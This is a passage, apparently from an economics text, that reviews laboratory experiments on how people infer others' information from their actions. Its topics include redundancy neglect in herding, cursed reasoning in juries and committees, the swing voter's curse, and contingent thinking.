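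Neither distrust nor cursedness can explain the last two cases, because participants did not have to work out what a guess or any other action revealed. Conlon and colleagues also rule out confusion, general trouble with probability, initial inattention and poor memory. The weight participants gave the evidence depended on whether they had done something to produce it. Eyster and Rabin reply to the overconfidence objection that people who draw balls from an urn have little reason to think their own draws more informative than anyone else's. This result weakens that reply, because people act as if their own draws were more informative, even though they may have little reason to think so.

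The finding is consistent with the evidence from beliefs elicited before and after a signal. De Filippis and colleagues measured how much people changed their beliefs when they saw their own signal, and found that they responded correctly when it confirmed what they already thought. Conlon and colleagues compared how people responded to their own evidence and to someone else's. People could weigh their own ball correctly but give too little weight to another person's, and discount that person's evidence further when the two disagree.

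The same preference for one's own evidence may affect the cascade experiments. Goeree and colleagues' students picked their own balls and saw only others' guesses. They might still have been somewhat reluctant to follow others if they had seen every ball. If so, a high χ estimated from such data would overstate how badly people read others' actions.

People also neglect others' evidence in tasks without urns. *Social information use and social information waste* (2021) cites a review of five kinds of experiment, including studies of how people use advice. The review found 45 studies in which people gave too little weight to what they learned from others and four in which they gave it too much.

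## Giving too much weight to guesses that were copied

People in the urn experiments were usually reluctant to follow others. But people can also rely on others too much, especially when they overlook how much those others relied on one another.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol each privately hold a number and take turns announcing the total of all the numbers so far. Ann holds 4 and says "4". Bob holds 3 and says "7". Carol holds 2. Bob's total already includes Ann's number, so Carol should add 2 to 7 and say "9". If she adds both announcements to her own number, she counts Ann's 4 twice and says "13". This mistake is called redundancy neglect, which means treating earlier choices as independent evidence although they were partly copied from one another.

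### How a naive crowd becomes sure of the wrong answer

Eyster and Rabin (2010) built this mistake into a model of herding. Each person in the model treats every earlier action as if it reflected only the private signal of the person who took it. A naive Carol understands that Bob's announcement depends on his number, but overlooks that he also listened to Ann. Eyster and Rabin suppose that she doesn't think about how Bob reached his total, not that she consciously believes he ignored Ann.

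In their main example, one of two equally likely states is true. Each person receives a signal, which may be almost useless or almost conclusive, and then states how probable she thinks each state is. Multiplying odds to combine evidence is the same as adding their logarithms, so beliefs behave like running totals. If s₁ is the logarithm of the odds implied by the first signal, s₂ by the second, and so on, the fourth person's belief should be

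s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄,

but a naive fourth person's belief is

4s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ + s₄.

The fourth person counts the first signal four times, once from the first person's statement, once from the second's and twice from the third's. The count doubles with each further person, so the tenth counts it 256 times. If the first few signals are misleading, people may never correct the mistake, even with unlimited better evidence.

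In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, naive crowds became certain of the wrong state about 11 percent of the time. By the tenth person, 11 percent of naive people were at least 95 percent sure of the wrong state, compared with 0.2 percent of people who reasoned correctly. Eyster and Rabin also prove that people who use Bayes' rule correctly can be this sure of the wrong state at most about 5 percent of the time, whatever information they receive. Their proof that naive crowds eventually become certain had a gap. *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”* (Sánchez Peña, 2026) closed it without changing the conclusion.

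A naive crowd can do worse than people who know nothing. Suppose people lose the squared distance between their stated probability and the truth. Someone with no information says 50 percent and loses 1/4, while a naive crowd is certain and wrong about a ninth of the time, so it loses about 1/9 on average. If the loss is instead the fourth power of the distance, which penalizes extreme errors much more than moderate ones, the uninformed person loses only 1/16, while the crowd still loses about 1/9. For people who reason correctly, seeing what others did never increases their average loss.

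The usual urn experiments cannot detect this error from guesses alone. When people can only name one of two urns, naive people follow a run of identical guesses, as they would in the standard equilibrium, but they become too confident. In Eyster and Rabin's example, people choose between two restaurants. Someone who reasons correctly is no surer that a restaurant is better after 98 of 100 diners have chosen it than after four of six have, because she knows that most of the 98 were copying. A naive person treats each diner's choice as new evidence, so she grows more confident as more diners choose the same restaurant.

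### Adding one entry or subtracting several

To make the error visible, Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, had 168 students at University College London play a version of the running-total game. The computer simulated 100 coin flips for each player, whose signal was the number of heads minus the number of tails. Each player saw the earlier players' entries, but not their signals, and had to estimate the sum of her own signal and all the earlier players' signals. An exact answer earned £24, and each unit of error reduced this by 25 pence, so an entry off by 96 or more earned nothing. Players did not learn the true totals until they had finished all three games.

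In half of the sessions, people moved one at a time for 24 turns. If everyone reasons correctly, the latest entry contains all the earlier signals, so a player should add her own signal to it and ignore the other entries.

In the other sessions, four people moved at once in each of six rounds. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sums of the signals in the first two rounds, and E₁ and E₂ the sums of the entries. First-round players enter their own signals, so E₁ = S₁. Each of the four second-round players adds S₁ to her own signal, so E₂ = S₂ + 4S₁. A third-round player wants S₁ + S₂, which is

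E₂ − 3E₁.

She should therefore add up the second-round entries, subtract three times the sum of the first-round entries, and add her own signal. In the fourth round, the correct combination of earlier entries is E₃ − 3E₂ + 9E₁.

Eyster and colleagues compare this subtraction to reading financial analysts' reports. If analysts read each other's reports from the previous day before writing their own, a merely good report today is bad news when all of yesterday's were glowing.

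The table shows what players did from the third turn or round onwards, when adding up all the earlier entries was no longer correct. The earnings are averages over whole games.

| | One at a time | Four at once |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the standard equilibrium | 75% | 16% |
| Added up all earlier entries | 5% | 23% |
| Entered only their own signal | 7% | 3% |
| Average earnings | £18.25 | £14.93 |
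| Earnings from entering only one's own signal | £16.99 | £18.32 |

When people moved one at a time, the median entry stayed close to the true total, and players earned more than they would have by ignoring everyone else. But only 17 percent of entries from the fourth turn onwards were exactly right, because one player's mistake carried over into later players' totals. Of the wrong entries, 72 percent were off in the direction that redundancy neglect predicts. In one game, several players added up all the earlier entries and drove the total above 1,800, before others returned to numbers near zero.

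These errors could do more damage in a longer game. When Eyster and colleagues simulated 48 turns with the same mix of players, the last player earned £8.26 on average. She would have earned £11.87 by adding up her own four signals and ignoring everyone else.

When four people moved at once, about 35 percent of entries followed the standard equilibrium in the third round and 10 percent did in the last three rounds. Because earlier players had made mistakes, even an equilibrium entry could miss the true total, and only 6 percent of entries in the last three rounds were exactly right. The true totals in the final round were mostly 10 to 70 away from zero, but the average entry was more than 600 away. Over the last three rounds, players earned £8.90 on average, compared with the £16.60 they would have earned by entering their own signals. Eyster and colleagues believe that theirs was the first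 experiment in which people did worse on average because they could learn from others.

The table below shows one of these games. A correct entry is the sum in the second column plus the player's own signal, which was always between −18 and 18 in this game.

| Round | True sum of earlier signals | The four entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −8, −10, −6, 6 |
| 2 | −18 | −20, −36, 2, −18 |
| 3 | −10 | −24, −98, −12, −96 |
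| 4 | −22 | −24, −150, −34, −26 |
| 5 | −22 | −16, −40, −584, −534 |
| 6 | −12 | −34, −1654, −2046, −1732 |

The entries of −98 and −96 in the third round and −1732 in the last round came from players who added up everything they saw. But the player who entered −2046 had correctly worked out the whole chain of additions and subtractions. Her answer would have been right if everyone before her had done the same. She should have suspected that they had not, since the sum of 21 such signals falls within 100 of zero about 97 percent of the time.

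Most people accounted for at least some of the redundancy. Someone who always adds up all the earlier entries counts each first-round signal 5 times in the third round, 25 times in the fourth and 625 times in the sixth. On average, players counted these signals about 3 times in the third and fourth rounds, 14 times in the fifth and 20 times in the sixth.

The correct calculation is also much harder when four people move at once, and some players were probably confused. But confusion alone should produce errors in both directions, and 78 percent of the errors were in the direction that redundancy neglect predicts. Mistaken beliefs about other players are harder to rule out. A player who thought that second-round players had ignored the first round would be right to add up both sets of entries, and she would make the same entry as someone who had never considered whether they had ignored it.

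### When people state probabilities

Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2021) found hardly any overcounting when people stated beliefs instead of totals, in *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*. A good was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and each person saw a ball whose colour indicated the correct value about seven times in ten. People in sequences of four or ten took turns stating the probability that the good was worth 100. Everyone after the first person did this twice, before and after seeing her own ball, as in the experiment by de Filippis and colleagues, which uses some of the same data.

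The first of these statements shows how much weight a person gives to each predecessor's signal. In the standard equilibrium, every signal has a weight of 1. Under naive herding, the latest signal has a weight of 1, the one before it 2, the one before that 4, and so on. Angrisani and colleagues compared these predictions with those of a third model, in which people doubt that others read their signals correctly and everyone knows about this doubt. In that model, all predecessors' signals have the same weight, below 1.

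The third model fitted best. The median person gave her own signal a weight close to 1 and each predecessor's signal a weight of about 0.49. Early signals did not appear to count for more than later ones. Another 30 people, who saw up to four balls themselves, gave all of them about the right weight, so general trouble with probability does not explain the low weight on predecessors' signals.

Angrisani and colleagues call this overconfidence, although their subjects did not overrate their own signals. Underinference would produce the same pattern. At a weight of 0.49, a predecessor's signal that should raise a person's belief from 50 to 70 percent raises it to only 60, as it would for a half-cursed person. If distrust of predecessors was the cause, it was excessive, because only 6 percent of people revised their beliefs in the wrong direction after seeing their own ball. That error rate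 by itself would justify a weight of about 0.87.

These results conflict less with the running-total experiment than they seem to, because Angrisani and colleagues had people move one at a time, and Eyster and colleagues also found little redundancy neglect in that format. The results do differ in that people discounted their predecessors' probabilities but mostly accepted their predecessors' totals. Angrisani and colleagues suggest that adding is easier, so people do it better and trust others to do it well. Their experiment does not show what would happen if several people stated probabilities at once.

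### When copied guesses help

Redundant guesses can even be useful. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) had groups of eight people guess 20 times whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. In every round, each person drew a ball that had a 60% chance of matching the urn's majority colour, and everyone saw all the balls. Some groups also saw one another's past guesses. These guesses contained no new evidence, so anyone who treated them as independent would have double-counted the balls.

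People who saw the guesses nevertheless did better. When the numbers of red and green balls were close, they named the more common colour 79 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for people who saw only the balls. They relied on others' guesses mainly in these close cases and largely ignored them when one colour was clearly more common. Counting up to 152 balls is tedious, and the majority's guess is a good check on one's own count.

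So copying can correct careless mistakes as well as spread them. The people in this experiment could also compare the guesses with the evidence behind them, unlike the players in the running-total game.

### How one kind of neglect can cause both errors

In their 2007 notes, Eyster and Rabin link redundancy neglect to cursedness by defining a naive person as someone who acts as if everyone else were fully cursed. A fully cursed Carol overlooks that Bob's announcement depends on his number, so she learns nothing from him. A naive Carol sees this but overlooks that Bob's announcement also depends on Ann's announcement, so she counts Ann's number again.

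The same person can be too sceptical of each announcement and still rely far too much on the first number. Suppose everyone in a running-total game adds up all the earlier announcements but gives each one half its proper weight. Each person then counts her immediate predecessor's number only 0.5 times. But the third person counts the first number 0.75 times, the fourth counts it 1.125 times and the tenth counts it about 13 times.

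Which error matters more depends partly on what people can see. Bidders in a sealed auction see none of their rivals' bids, so they have nothing to count twice. Eyster and Rabin show that naive people make no mistake if each sees only her immediate predecessor's stated belief, because they adopt that belief and never see the earlier ones it was based on. When people move one at a time and see everything, trusting the latest total still works, but it fails once several people have drawn on the same earlier reports. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019), seeing others' choices improved people's accuracy twice as much when they saw relatively few of their predecessors, even though someone who reasons correctly has no reason to do worse when she sees more.

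Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) note that in almost all settings, people who reasoned correctly would copy others only to a limited extent and often have to subtract what earlier people did. Most social learning experiments use one of the few arrangements that require no subtraction, so they may understate how much people overcount.

These experiments also focus on how people weigh their own signal against everyone else's, but Eyster and Rabin argue that a crowd's long-run accuracy depends more on how people weigh early signals against late ones. Partial cursedness limits how confident a naive crowd can become, but doesn't ensure that the crowd is right. If it caps people's confidence at 90 percent, they can still become 90 percent sure of something false.

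## Votes in juries and committees

Committee members who vote by secret ballot, like bidders in a sealed auction, have to act before they know what the others have done, so they cannot copy one another. A vote matters only if it is pivotal, meaning that it changes the group's decision, just as a bid matters only if it wins. A careful voter therefore considers what the others probably know if their votes have left the decision to her.

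### One innocent signal against five guilty votes

Suppose six jurors can convict a defendant only if all six vote guilty. Guilt and innocence are initially equally likely. Each juror wants only the right verdict and privately receives a signal that is right 70 percent of the time. A juror whose signal points to innocence puts the probability of guilt at 30 percent. Judging by her signal alone, voting innocent seems right.

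But if any of the other five votes innocent, the jury acquits whatever she does. Her vote is pivotal only if all five vote guilty. If they do so only when their signals point to guilt, there are five guilty signals against her innocent one. One of the five cancels hers, and the other four put the odds of guilt at

(7/3)⁴ ≈ 30:1,

or about 97 percent. She should vote guilty.

The other jurors can reason the same way, though. If everyone with an innocent signal voted guilty, the votes would reveal nothing, and she should go back to following her own signal. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in 1998 that the standard equilibrium lies between these extremes. Jurors with guilty signals always vote guilty. Jurors with innocent signals vote guilty with a probability σ that leaves them indifferent between the two votes, which happens when five guilty votes exactly balance one innocent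 signal:

[(0.7 + 0.3σ)/(0.3 + 0.7σ)]⁵ = 7/3.

The numerator is the chance that a juror votes guilty if the defendant is guilty, and the denominator is the same chance if he is innocent. The solution is σ = 0.65. In a jury of three, the exponent is 2 and σ is 0.31.

Eyster and Rabin calculate how cursed jurors would vote. A fully cursed juror learns nothing from being pivotal, so she still puts the probability of guilt at 30 percent and votes innocent. If the others follow their signals, a juror cursed to degree χ puts that probability at 0.3χ + 0.97(1 − χ) when she is pivotal, so she votes guilty if χ is below about 0.7. In a jury of three, where being pivotal is weaker evidence, she votes guilty only if χ is below 0.5.

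The table shows how often six jurors would reach the right verdict. Under majority rule, four guilty votes are enough to convict, and both cursed and standard jurors follow their signals.

| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, fully cursed | 0.1% | 88% | 56% |
| Unanimity, standard equilibrium | 19% | 49% | 66% |
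| Majority, either kind of juror | 7% | 26% | 84% |

In the standard equilibrium here, unanimity makes convicting the innocent more likely, because jurors with innocent signals so often vote guilty. People usually defend the rule as a protection for the innocent. Fully cursed jurors almost never convict an innocent defendant under unanimity, but they let most guilty ones go.

In a very large electorate, the choice of voting rule matters more if voters are cursed. Suppose a measure needs 75 percent of the votes, and 70 percent of voters receive a favourable signal when the measure is good. Fully cursed voters follow their signals, so they never pass a good measure. In the standard equilibrium, about half of those with unfavourable signals vote for the measure. It then gets about 84 percent of the votes if it is good and 64 percent if it is bad, so the electorate makes the right decision in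 both cases. Eyster and Rabin conclude that an electorate of very cursed voters needs a rule that works when people vote naively.

### Laboratory juries

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested these predictions with Caltech students in groups of three and six. One urn held seven "guilty" balls and three "innocent" ones, and the other held the reverse, although the experimenters called the balls red and blue. Each student privately drew a ball, then voted. Each member earned 50 cents if the group's decision matched the urn and 5 cents otherwise.

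The next table covers students who drew an innocent ball and voted under the unanimity rule. The last two columns come from Eyster and Rabin's reanalysis. They give the better vote, given how the others actually voted, and how much the worse vote reduced the chance of a correct decision.

| Jury size | Guilty votes, standard prediction | Guilty votes, fully cursed prediction | Guilty votes observed | Better vote | Cost of the worse vote |
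|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 0% | 36% | Innocent | 2 points |
| 6 | 65% | 0% | 48% | Guilty | 3 points |

Only the larger juries erred in the direction that cursedness predicts. In juries of three, people with innocent signals voted guilty slightly more often than in the standard equilibrium, and far more often than a cursed juror would. Eyster and Rabin calculate that these jurors would be indifferent between the two votes if χ were 0.32 in juries of six and −0.17 in juries of three, but the second value is outside the range the model allows. They concede that the data by themselves offer little support for cursedness.

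They reply that people made the more harmful mistake more often. Among people with innocent signals, 36 percent made the less harmful mistake of voting guilty in juries of three, while 52 percent made the more harmful mistake of voting innocent in juries of six. The quantal response model, in which people err at random but make harmful errors less often, predicts the opposite. Counting only pivotal votes, the difference in harm is larger, at 6 percentage points for the first mistake and 19 for the second.

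This argument is reasonable, but it rests on one comparison with very little money at stake. A correct decision was worth 45 cents more than a wrong one, so the mistake cost each member about 1.4 cents on average in the larger juries and about 0.9 cents in the smaller ones. Mistakes that cost much more were also much rarer. People with guilty signals voted innocent only 5 percent of the time, a mistake that reduced the chance of a correct decision by 20 percentage points. Under majority rule, people with innocent signals voted guilty 14 percent of the time, which reduced that chance by 14 points.

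Guilty votes that match the standard prediction need not come from reasoning about pivotal votes. Under unanimity, a single innocent vote settles the verdict, and Esponda and Vespa (2012) point out in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* that some people may vote guilty to avoid making the final decision. A juror may also expect someone else to vote innocent, in which case the jury will acquit however she votes. Without knowing what jurors expected of one another, a researcher cannot tell from a guilty vote whether the juror inferred anything from being pivotal.

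### Voters who know nothing

Being pivotal can also be a reason to abstain. Suppose you sit on a committee of three that has to choose between two equally promising candidates, and a coin toss settles ties. You know nothing about the candidates. Each of your two colleagues has a 50 percent chance of knowing which one is better, and abstains otherwise.

If you abstain, the better candidate wins whenever at least one colleague is informed, which happens 3/4 of the time. The rest of the time a coin toss decides, so the committee is right 7/8 of the time overall. Voting can't help when both colleagues abstain, because your guess is no better than a coin toss. But when exactly one of them votes, you have an even chance of voting the other way and turning a correct decision into a tie. If you always vote, the committee is right only 3/4 of the time.

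An uninformed voter whose vote decides the outcome has probably cancelled the vote of someone better informed. Feddersen and Pesendorfer called this the swing voter's curse, by analogy with the winner's curse.

If the committee also has a partisan who always votes for candidate A, it is right 75 percent of the time when you abstain and 56 percent of the time when you vote for A. Voting for B cancels the partisan's vote and leaves the decision to the informed members, which brings the rate back to 87.5 percent. Voting for B is therefore your best choice, even though you have no reason to think B is better.

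Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2010), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, found that people behave much as theory predicts. Uninformed voters often abstained, and when there were partisans, they tended to vote against the partisans. Voters did not adjust their behavior fully, and some adjusted more than others, but turnout, winning margins and the quality of group decisions came close to the predictions.

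These results are more encouraging than those from auctions, where people allow too little for what winning implies. One reason may be that uninformed voters can make the right choice by following a familiar rule, "leave it to people who know", without working out when their votes would be pivotal. Esponda and Vespa cite Rebecca Morton and Jean-Robert Tyran, who argue that delegating to better-informed voters is probably a social norm. A voter could likewise offset a partisan's vote because she feels that a biased vote needs balancing. A juror with an innocent signal has no such rule to follow, and has to work out why she should vote against her own evidence.

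Abstention is also a weak test of cursedness when the candidates are equally promising. A fully cursed voter with no information is then indifferent between abstaining and voting for either candidate, so she might abstain too. If one candidate were slightly more likely to be better, she would vote for that candidate, whereas a voter who understood the curse might still abstain. It is harder to explain by indifference why uninformed voters vote to offset partisans, since indifferent voters would be as likely to vote with the partisans as against them.

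### A committee with two computers

To test whether people can do the reasoning, an experimenter has to remove easier routes to the right answer and uncertainty about the other voters. *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014) did this with an early form of the voting problem that Niederle and Vespa describe. A subject and two computers voted on the colour of a ball from a jar of ten red and blue balls in known proportions, and the subject earned $2 if the majority was right.

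Both computers received the ball's color and followed the same rule, which the subject could read on the screen. If the ball was red, they voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a stated probability, such as 50 percent, and otherwise voted red.

If the ball is red, both computers vote red and decide the outcome. The subject's vote can matter only if the ball is blue, so she should always vote blue, even when nine of the ten balls are red. With seven red balls and a 50 percent rule, the computers disagree 15 percent of the time, and voting red costs her $2 each time they do.

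This reasoning doesn't require arithmetic or Bayes' rule, because a disagreement between the computers proves that the ball is blue. The subject knows the computers' rule, so she doesn't have to guess how they behave. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter either, since voting blue never does worse than voting red.

In the 2012 version of their study, subjects voted in 45 rounds in which the jar and the computers' rule kept changing. Esponda and Vespa also swapped the colours in some rounds so that a subject could not succeed by always voting blue. They counted subjects as successful if they had begun to vote correctly by the 40th round and continued to do so. Only 19 percent of the 60 subjects who received no feedback succeeded, compared with 47 percent of the 58 who saw the ball's colour, all three votes and their own earnings after every round.

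People who worked out how to vote correctly seldom made another mistake, but those who hadn't were hard to help. After the main rounds, the researchers asked two leading questions: how likely the ball is to be blue if the computers disagree, and whether the subject's vote can change the majority if the ball is red. Of the 76 people who were still voting wrongly, 38 answered the first question correctly, but only one began to vote correctly afterwards. The second question got 62 correct answers, and five people changed how they voted.

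A written explanation of why subjects should vote blue had a larger effect, raising the share of successful subjects from 28 to 57 percent among those without feedback and from 52 to 62 percent among those with it. The first round after the explanation was identical to the example in the text, and 75 percent voted correctly. Many of them voted incorrectly again when the colours were reversed.

The changing jars and rules do not seem to have caused the subjects' difficulties. In an online appendix, Esponda and Vespa report that 59 other people played with the same jar and rule in every round and could see their full history on the screen. By the 40th round, 49 percent were successful, almost the same as before. About nine in ten subjects had correctly answered paid questions about the instructions.

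Most of the wrong votes followed one of two patterns. Some people voted for the colour with more balls in the jar, as a fully cursed voter would. Others voted for the colour that the computers were more likely to choose. Suppose the jar has four red balls and six blue ones, and the computers vote blue only a quarter of the time when the ball is blue. Each computer then votes red 85 percent of the time, so the first group would vote blue and the second red. Of 79 unsuccessful subjects, 67 voted consistently with one of these patterns or a mixture of the two. One person wrote out the formula for the computers' average vote as advice to a future subject.

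The second pattern also matters for the jury experiments. People who want to vote with the majority notice how often others take each action but infer nothing from it. In a unanimous jury, where guilty votes are common, such people would vote guilty even when their own signals point to innocence, and so could look like sophisticated jurors.

### Seeing the votes first

Esponda and Vespa then let 58 new subjects see the computers' votes before voting. A subject's vote could affect the outcome only when the computers disagreed, and then she just had to realise that the ball was blue.

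The computers seldom disagreed, so the median subject faced only seven such rounds out of 45. The researchers therefore also asked subjects to recommend votes to a partner, mostly for cases in which the computers had disagreed. This gave each subject about 41 decisions that mattered.

Roughly three quarters of these subjects chose correctly when they saw that the computers disagreed. The researchers then asked them to advise someone who would vote without seeing the computers' votes. Of those who had chosen correctly before, 79 percent gave the wrong advice. Even after long practice with visible votes, they did little better at the original problem than people who had never seen the votes.

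The same people could therefore draw the inference in one situation and not in the other. In both, they knew the computers' rule and had to infer from disagreement that the ball was blue. When the votes were hidden, they also had to realise that disagreement was the only case that mattered, and most of the failures came from not realising this. Traders similarly have more trouble drawing inferences when they have to place orders before seeing a price.

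This is difficult to reconcile with a fixed χ. When the jar has seven red balls, a voter cursed to degree χ puts the probability of a blue ball at 1 − 0.7χ after a disagreement. She therefore votes blue if χ is below about 0.71, whether she has seen the votes or only imagined them. No single χ fits someone who votes blue in one case and red in the other. Cohen and Li's sequential model describes such a voter better.

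Failing to think of the right case does not explain everyone's mistakes. About a quarter of the subjects made mistakes even when they could see the votes. In Louis's experiment with barrels of apples, only about a third of people showed the same contrast. The share of people whose only difficulty is thinking of the right case probably depends on how easy the inference is once they have thought of it, and with these computers it was very easy. In the later version of the task, almost half the subjects still voted wrongly after the instructions had pointed them to the one case that mattered, so they must have had some other difficulty.

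### The same trap without private information

In a third experiment by Esponda and Vespa, the computers had no information about the ball's colour. The subject earned $2 if at least one of the three votes matched it. The first computer voted red with a stated probability. If it voted blue, the second voted red, so there was always at least one red vote. The subject should therefore have voted blue, which would have guaranteed a vote for each colour and so the $2.

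Nobody's vote contained any information about the ball, but 65 percent of the 61 subjects still failed to vote correctly. As in Charness and Levin's card game, people made a mistake that looks like underinference when there was no private information for a cursed player to neglect. Esponda and Vespa have since studied contingent thinking across several tasks in a common experiment.

### Learning only from what the committee chose

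In the voting experiment with feedback, subjects saw the colour of the ball after every round, whatever the committee had decided. Real committees often learn less; for example, a bank that rejects a loan never finds out whether the borrower would have repaid it.

Imagine a three-member committee that votes by majority on whether to fund projects, half of which are good. Your two colleagues each support a good project 80 percent of the time and a bad one 20 percent of the time. If you always vote yes, a project is funded unless both colleagues oppose it. The committee funds 96 percent of the good projects and 36 percent of the bad ones, so about 73 percent of the funded projects are good.

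Your vote on a project matters only when your colleagues disagree. They disagree equally often about good and bad projects, so when your vote matters, the project has only a 50 percent chance of success. If projects are worth funding only when that chance exceeds 60 percent, you should vote no, even though the committee's record might lead you to estimate the chance at 73 percent and vote yes.

Voting more cautiously doesn't make the results less misleading either. If you always vote no, the committee funds only projects that both colleagues support, and 94 percent of them succeed. The success rate is higher than before because each project now needs both colleagues' support. To learn the right lesson from the results, you would have to ignore unanimous decisions and look at the projects that you and one colleague supported and the other opposed.

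Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, tested whether people correct for selection in the feedback they receive. Subjects learned about an option's results only when the committee chose it. The data they saw were enough for someone who understood this selection to correct for it, but almost nobody made the best use of them.

But their behaviour was far from random. According to the paper's supplement, the subjects whose choices settled down used an average cutoff of 1.90 (median 1.75) for switching between the options when there was no selection, and 2.29 (median 2.38) when there was. People evidently responded to the results they saw without asking why they saw those and not others.

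Experience therefore does not reliably correct poor voting. Nearly half the subjects on the committees with computers eventually voted correctly when they had full feedback. With selected feedback, a person can see many rounds of results and still learn the wrong success rate, because more results of the same kind only make her more certain of it. The two experiments used different tasks, so comparing their success rates cannot show how much of the difference is due to selection.

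### Talking before the vote

Jurors normally deliberate before they vote. If six jurors truthfully report signals that are each right 70 percent of the time, and then all vote for the verdict that most of the signals favour, they will be right about 84 percent of the time under any voting rule. Without discussion, a jury that must be unanimous is right 66 percent of the time in the standard equilibrium and 56 percent of the time with fully cursed voting. Discussion could therefore improve such a jury's accuracy more than perfect reasoning about pivotal votes, and jurors who share their signals don't need that reasoning.

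In one treatment, Guarnaschelli and colleagues allowed deliberation through a straw poll before the binding vote. Most people voted in line with their signals in the poll, so the others could observe votes that reflected private information instead of having to imagine them. In 2011 Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv reported an experiment in which groups could exchange messages freely before voting by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity. Without messages, the three rules led to different results, broadly as theory predicts. With messages, people generally told one another their signals, the differences between the rules shrank, and groups made better decisions under all three.

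Showing people earlier votes may help them less than letting them talk. Esponda and Vespa mention a 2008 experiment by Ali and colleagues, which found few overall differences between juries that voted simultaneously and juries that voted in turn. Seeing the computers' votes had a large benefit, but a human juror's vote is much weaker evidence than a disagreement between the computers, because the juror may have misunderstood the task or voted against her own signal for strategic reasons. Her vote is therefore harder to interpret than a direct statement of what her signal was.

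Discussion works less well when people have to share an argument instead of a piece of evidence, as the groups in the takeover game did. But even when jurors share evidence, if they discount what others report as much as Conlon and colleagues' subjects did, a juror who hears five others report guilty signals may still go by her own innocent one.

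## What the experiments share and where they differ

Jurors, bidders, traders and people guessing about urns all have to infer what others know from how those others act. The table compares the main experiments. Another person's action is "imagined" if participants have to choose before they know whether it will happen.

| Setting | What people should infer | Seen or imagined | Main error | Effect of experience |
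|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover game | A seller who accepts probably has a poor company | Imagined | Average offer of 57 when the best is 0 | Falls to 55 in 20 rounds |
| Takeover game, narrow range of values | A higher offer brings in better companies | Imagined | Average offer of $0.74 when the best is $1.00 | Little evidence |
| Cards with no seller | A successful bid buys a low card | Imagined | Average bids of 63 to 68 when the best is 40 | Very small |
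| Speculative bets | A partner who bets probably has good news | Imagined | Many bets that can only lose | Small |
| Asset prices | The price reflects other traders' news | Both | 37% of key trades fit ignoring an imagined price, 19% a seen one | Some, in a related market |
| Undisclosed values | A silent seller has a poor object | Seen | Buyers pay 8 cents too much | Falls to 4 cents |
| Sealed common-value auctions | The winner has probably overestimated the value | Imagined | Beginners lose $2.57 instead of earning $1.90 | Large, partly because losers drop out |
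| Guessing in turn | Earlier guesses reveal others' balls | Seen | People follow others at odds of about 1.6:1 to 2.1:1, not 1:1 | Little evidence |
| Running totals, four people at once | Earlier totals overlap | Seen | People count the first signals about 20 times by the last round | Not tested |
| Unanimous juries of six | Five guilty votes outweigh one innocent signal | Imagined | 48% guilty votes after an innocent signal, not 65% | Little evidence |
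| Committee with two computers | If the computers disagree, the ball is blue | Both | 22% vote correctly with imagined votes, 76% with seen ones | 47% learn with feedback, 19% without |

These errors are measured in dollars, votes or odds, so their sizes are hard to compare. Their direction is clearer, because in most rows people react too little to what an action reveals, whether this makes them offer too much or too little. The main exception is the running-total game, where people gave the first players' signals far too much weight. Juries of three, which the table leaves out, showed no sign of underinference.

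### Actions people have seen

The rows differ in too many ways to show whether seeing an action helps. Experiments that ran the same task in both formats give better evidence. Voters, traders and the players in Louis's barrel game did better after seeing what others had done, and bidders lost less in the Dutch auction than with sealed bids.

But people do not always correctly interpret actions they have observed. In the urn experiments, they saw every earlier guess and still followed others too rarely. Buyers who knew which sellers had stayed silent still overpaid. One reason may be that another person's guess is weaker evidence than a disagreement between the committee's computers. People also discount other people's evidence when there is no action to interpret. Conlon and colleagues found this when participants watched a teammate draw balls.

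*Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2023) separated the effect of imagining evidence from the general tendency to underuse it. Its task involved no other people. A computer picked one of two bags at random and drew a ball from it. Participants knew how many blue and orange balls each bag held, and estimated the probability that the ball came from each bag. One group saw the ball first. A second group answered before seeing it, once for a blue ball and once for an orange one. A third group also answered in advance, but for only one colour, which the computer chose at random. Each group had 150 people, and each person played ten rounds.

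By Bayes' rule, the answers should be the same in all three groups. The table shows how far the answers were from the correct probability on average, and the weight α that people gave the evidence. Someone with weight α treats odds of λ:1 as λ^α:1, so the correct weight is 1.

| Group | Average error, percentage points | Weight on the evidence (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the ball | 7.2 | 0.76 |
| Imagined both colours | 9.6 | 0.70 |
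| Imagined one colour | 11.2 | 0.63 |

On its own, a weight of 0.76 turns odds of 9:1 into about 5:1, and a weight of 0.63 turns them into 4:1. People therefore learned too little from a ball they had seen, and even less from one they had to imagine. Considering both colours together offset the harm only when the two bags were mirror images of each other. The difference in α between the first two groups could be due to chance, but the difference in average error is probably not.

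An answer given in advance counted for payment only if the ball turned out to be the colour the answer was for, so people may have taken less care over these answers. Aina and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter, because stronger incentives have not made people more accurate in similar tasks. Only one of the 38 economists who made predictions before the experiment correctly expected people to be less accurate when they answered in advance for both colours.

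### Asking about the case that matters

If people neglect the one case in which their choice matters, asking them about that case should help, even if they learn nothing new. Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, tested this in five well-known problems. Under the sure-thing principle, which comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, if options pay the same unless a certain event happens, a person should choose between them as she would if she knew that the event had happened.

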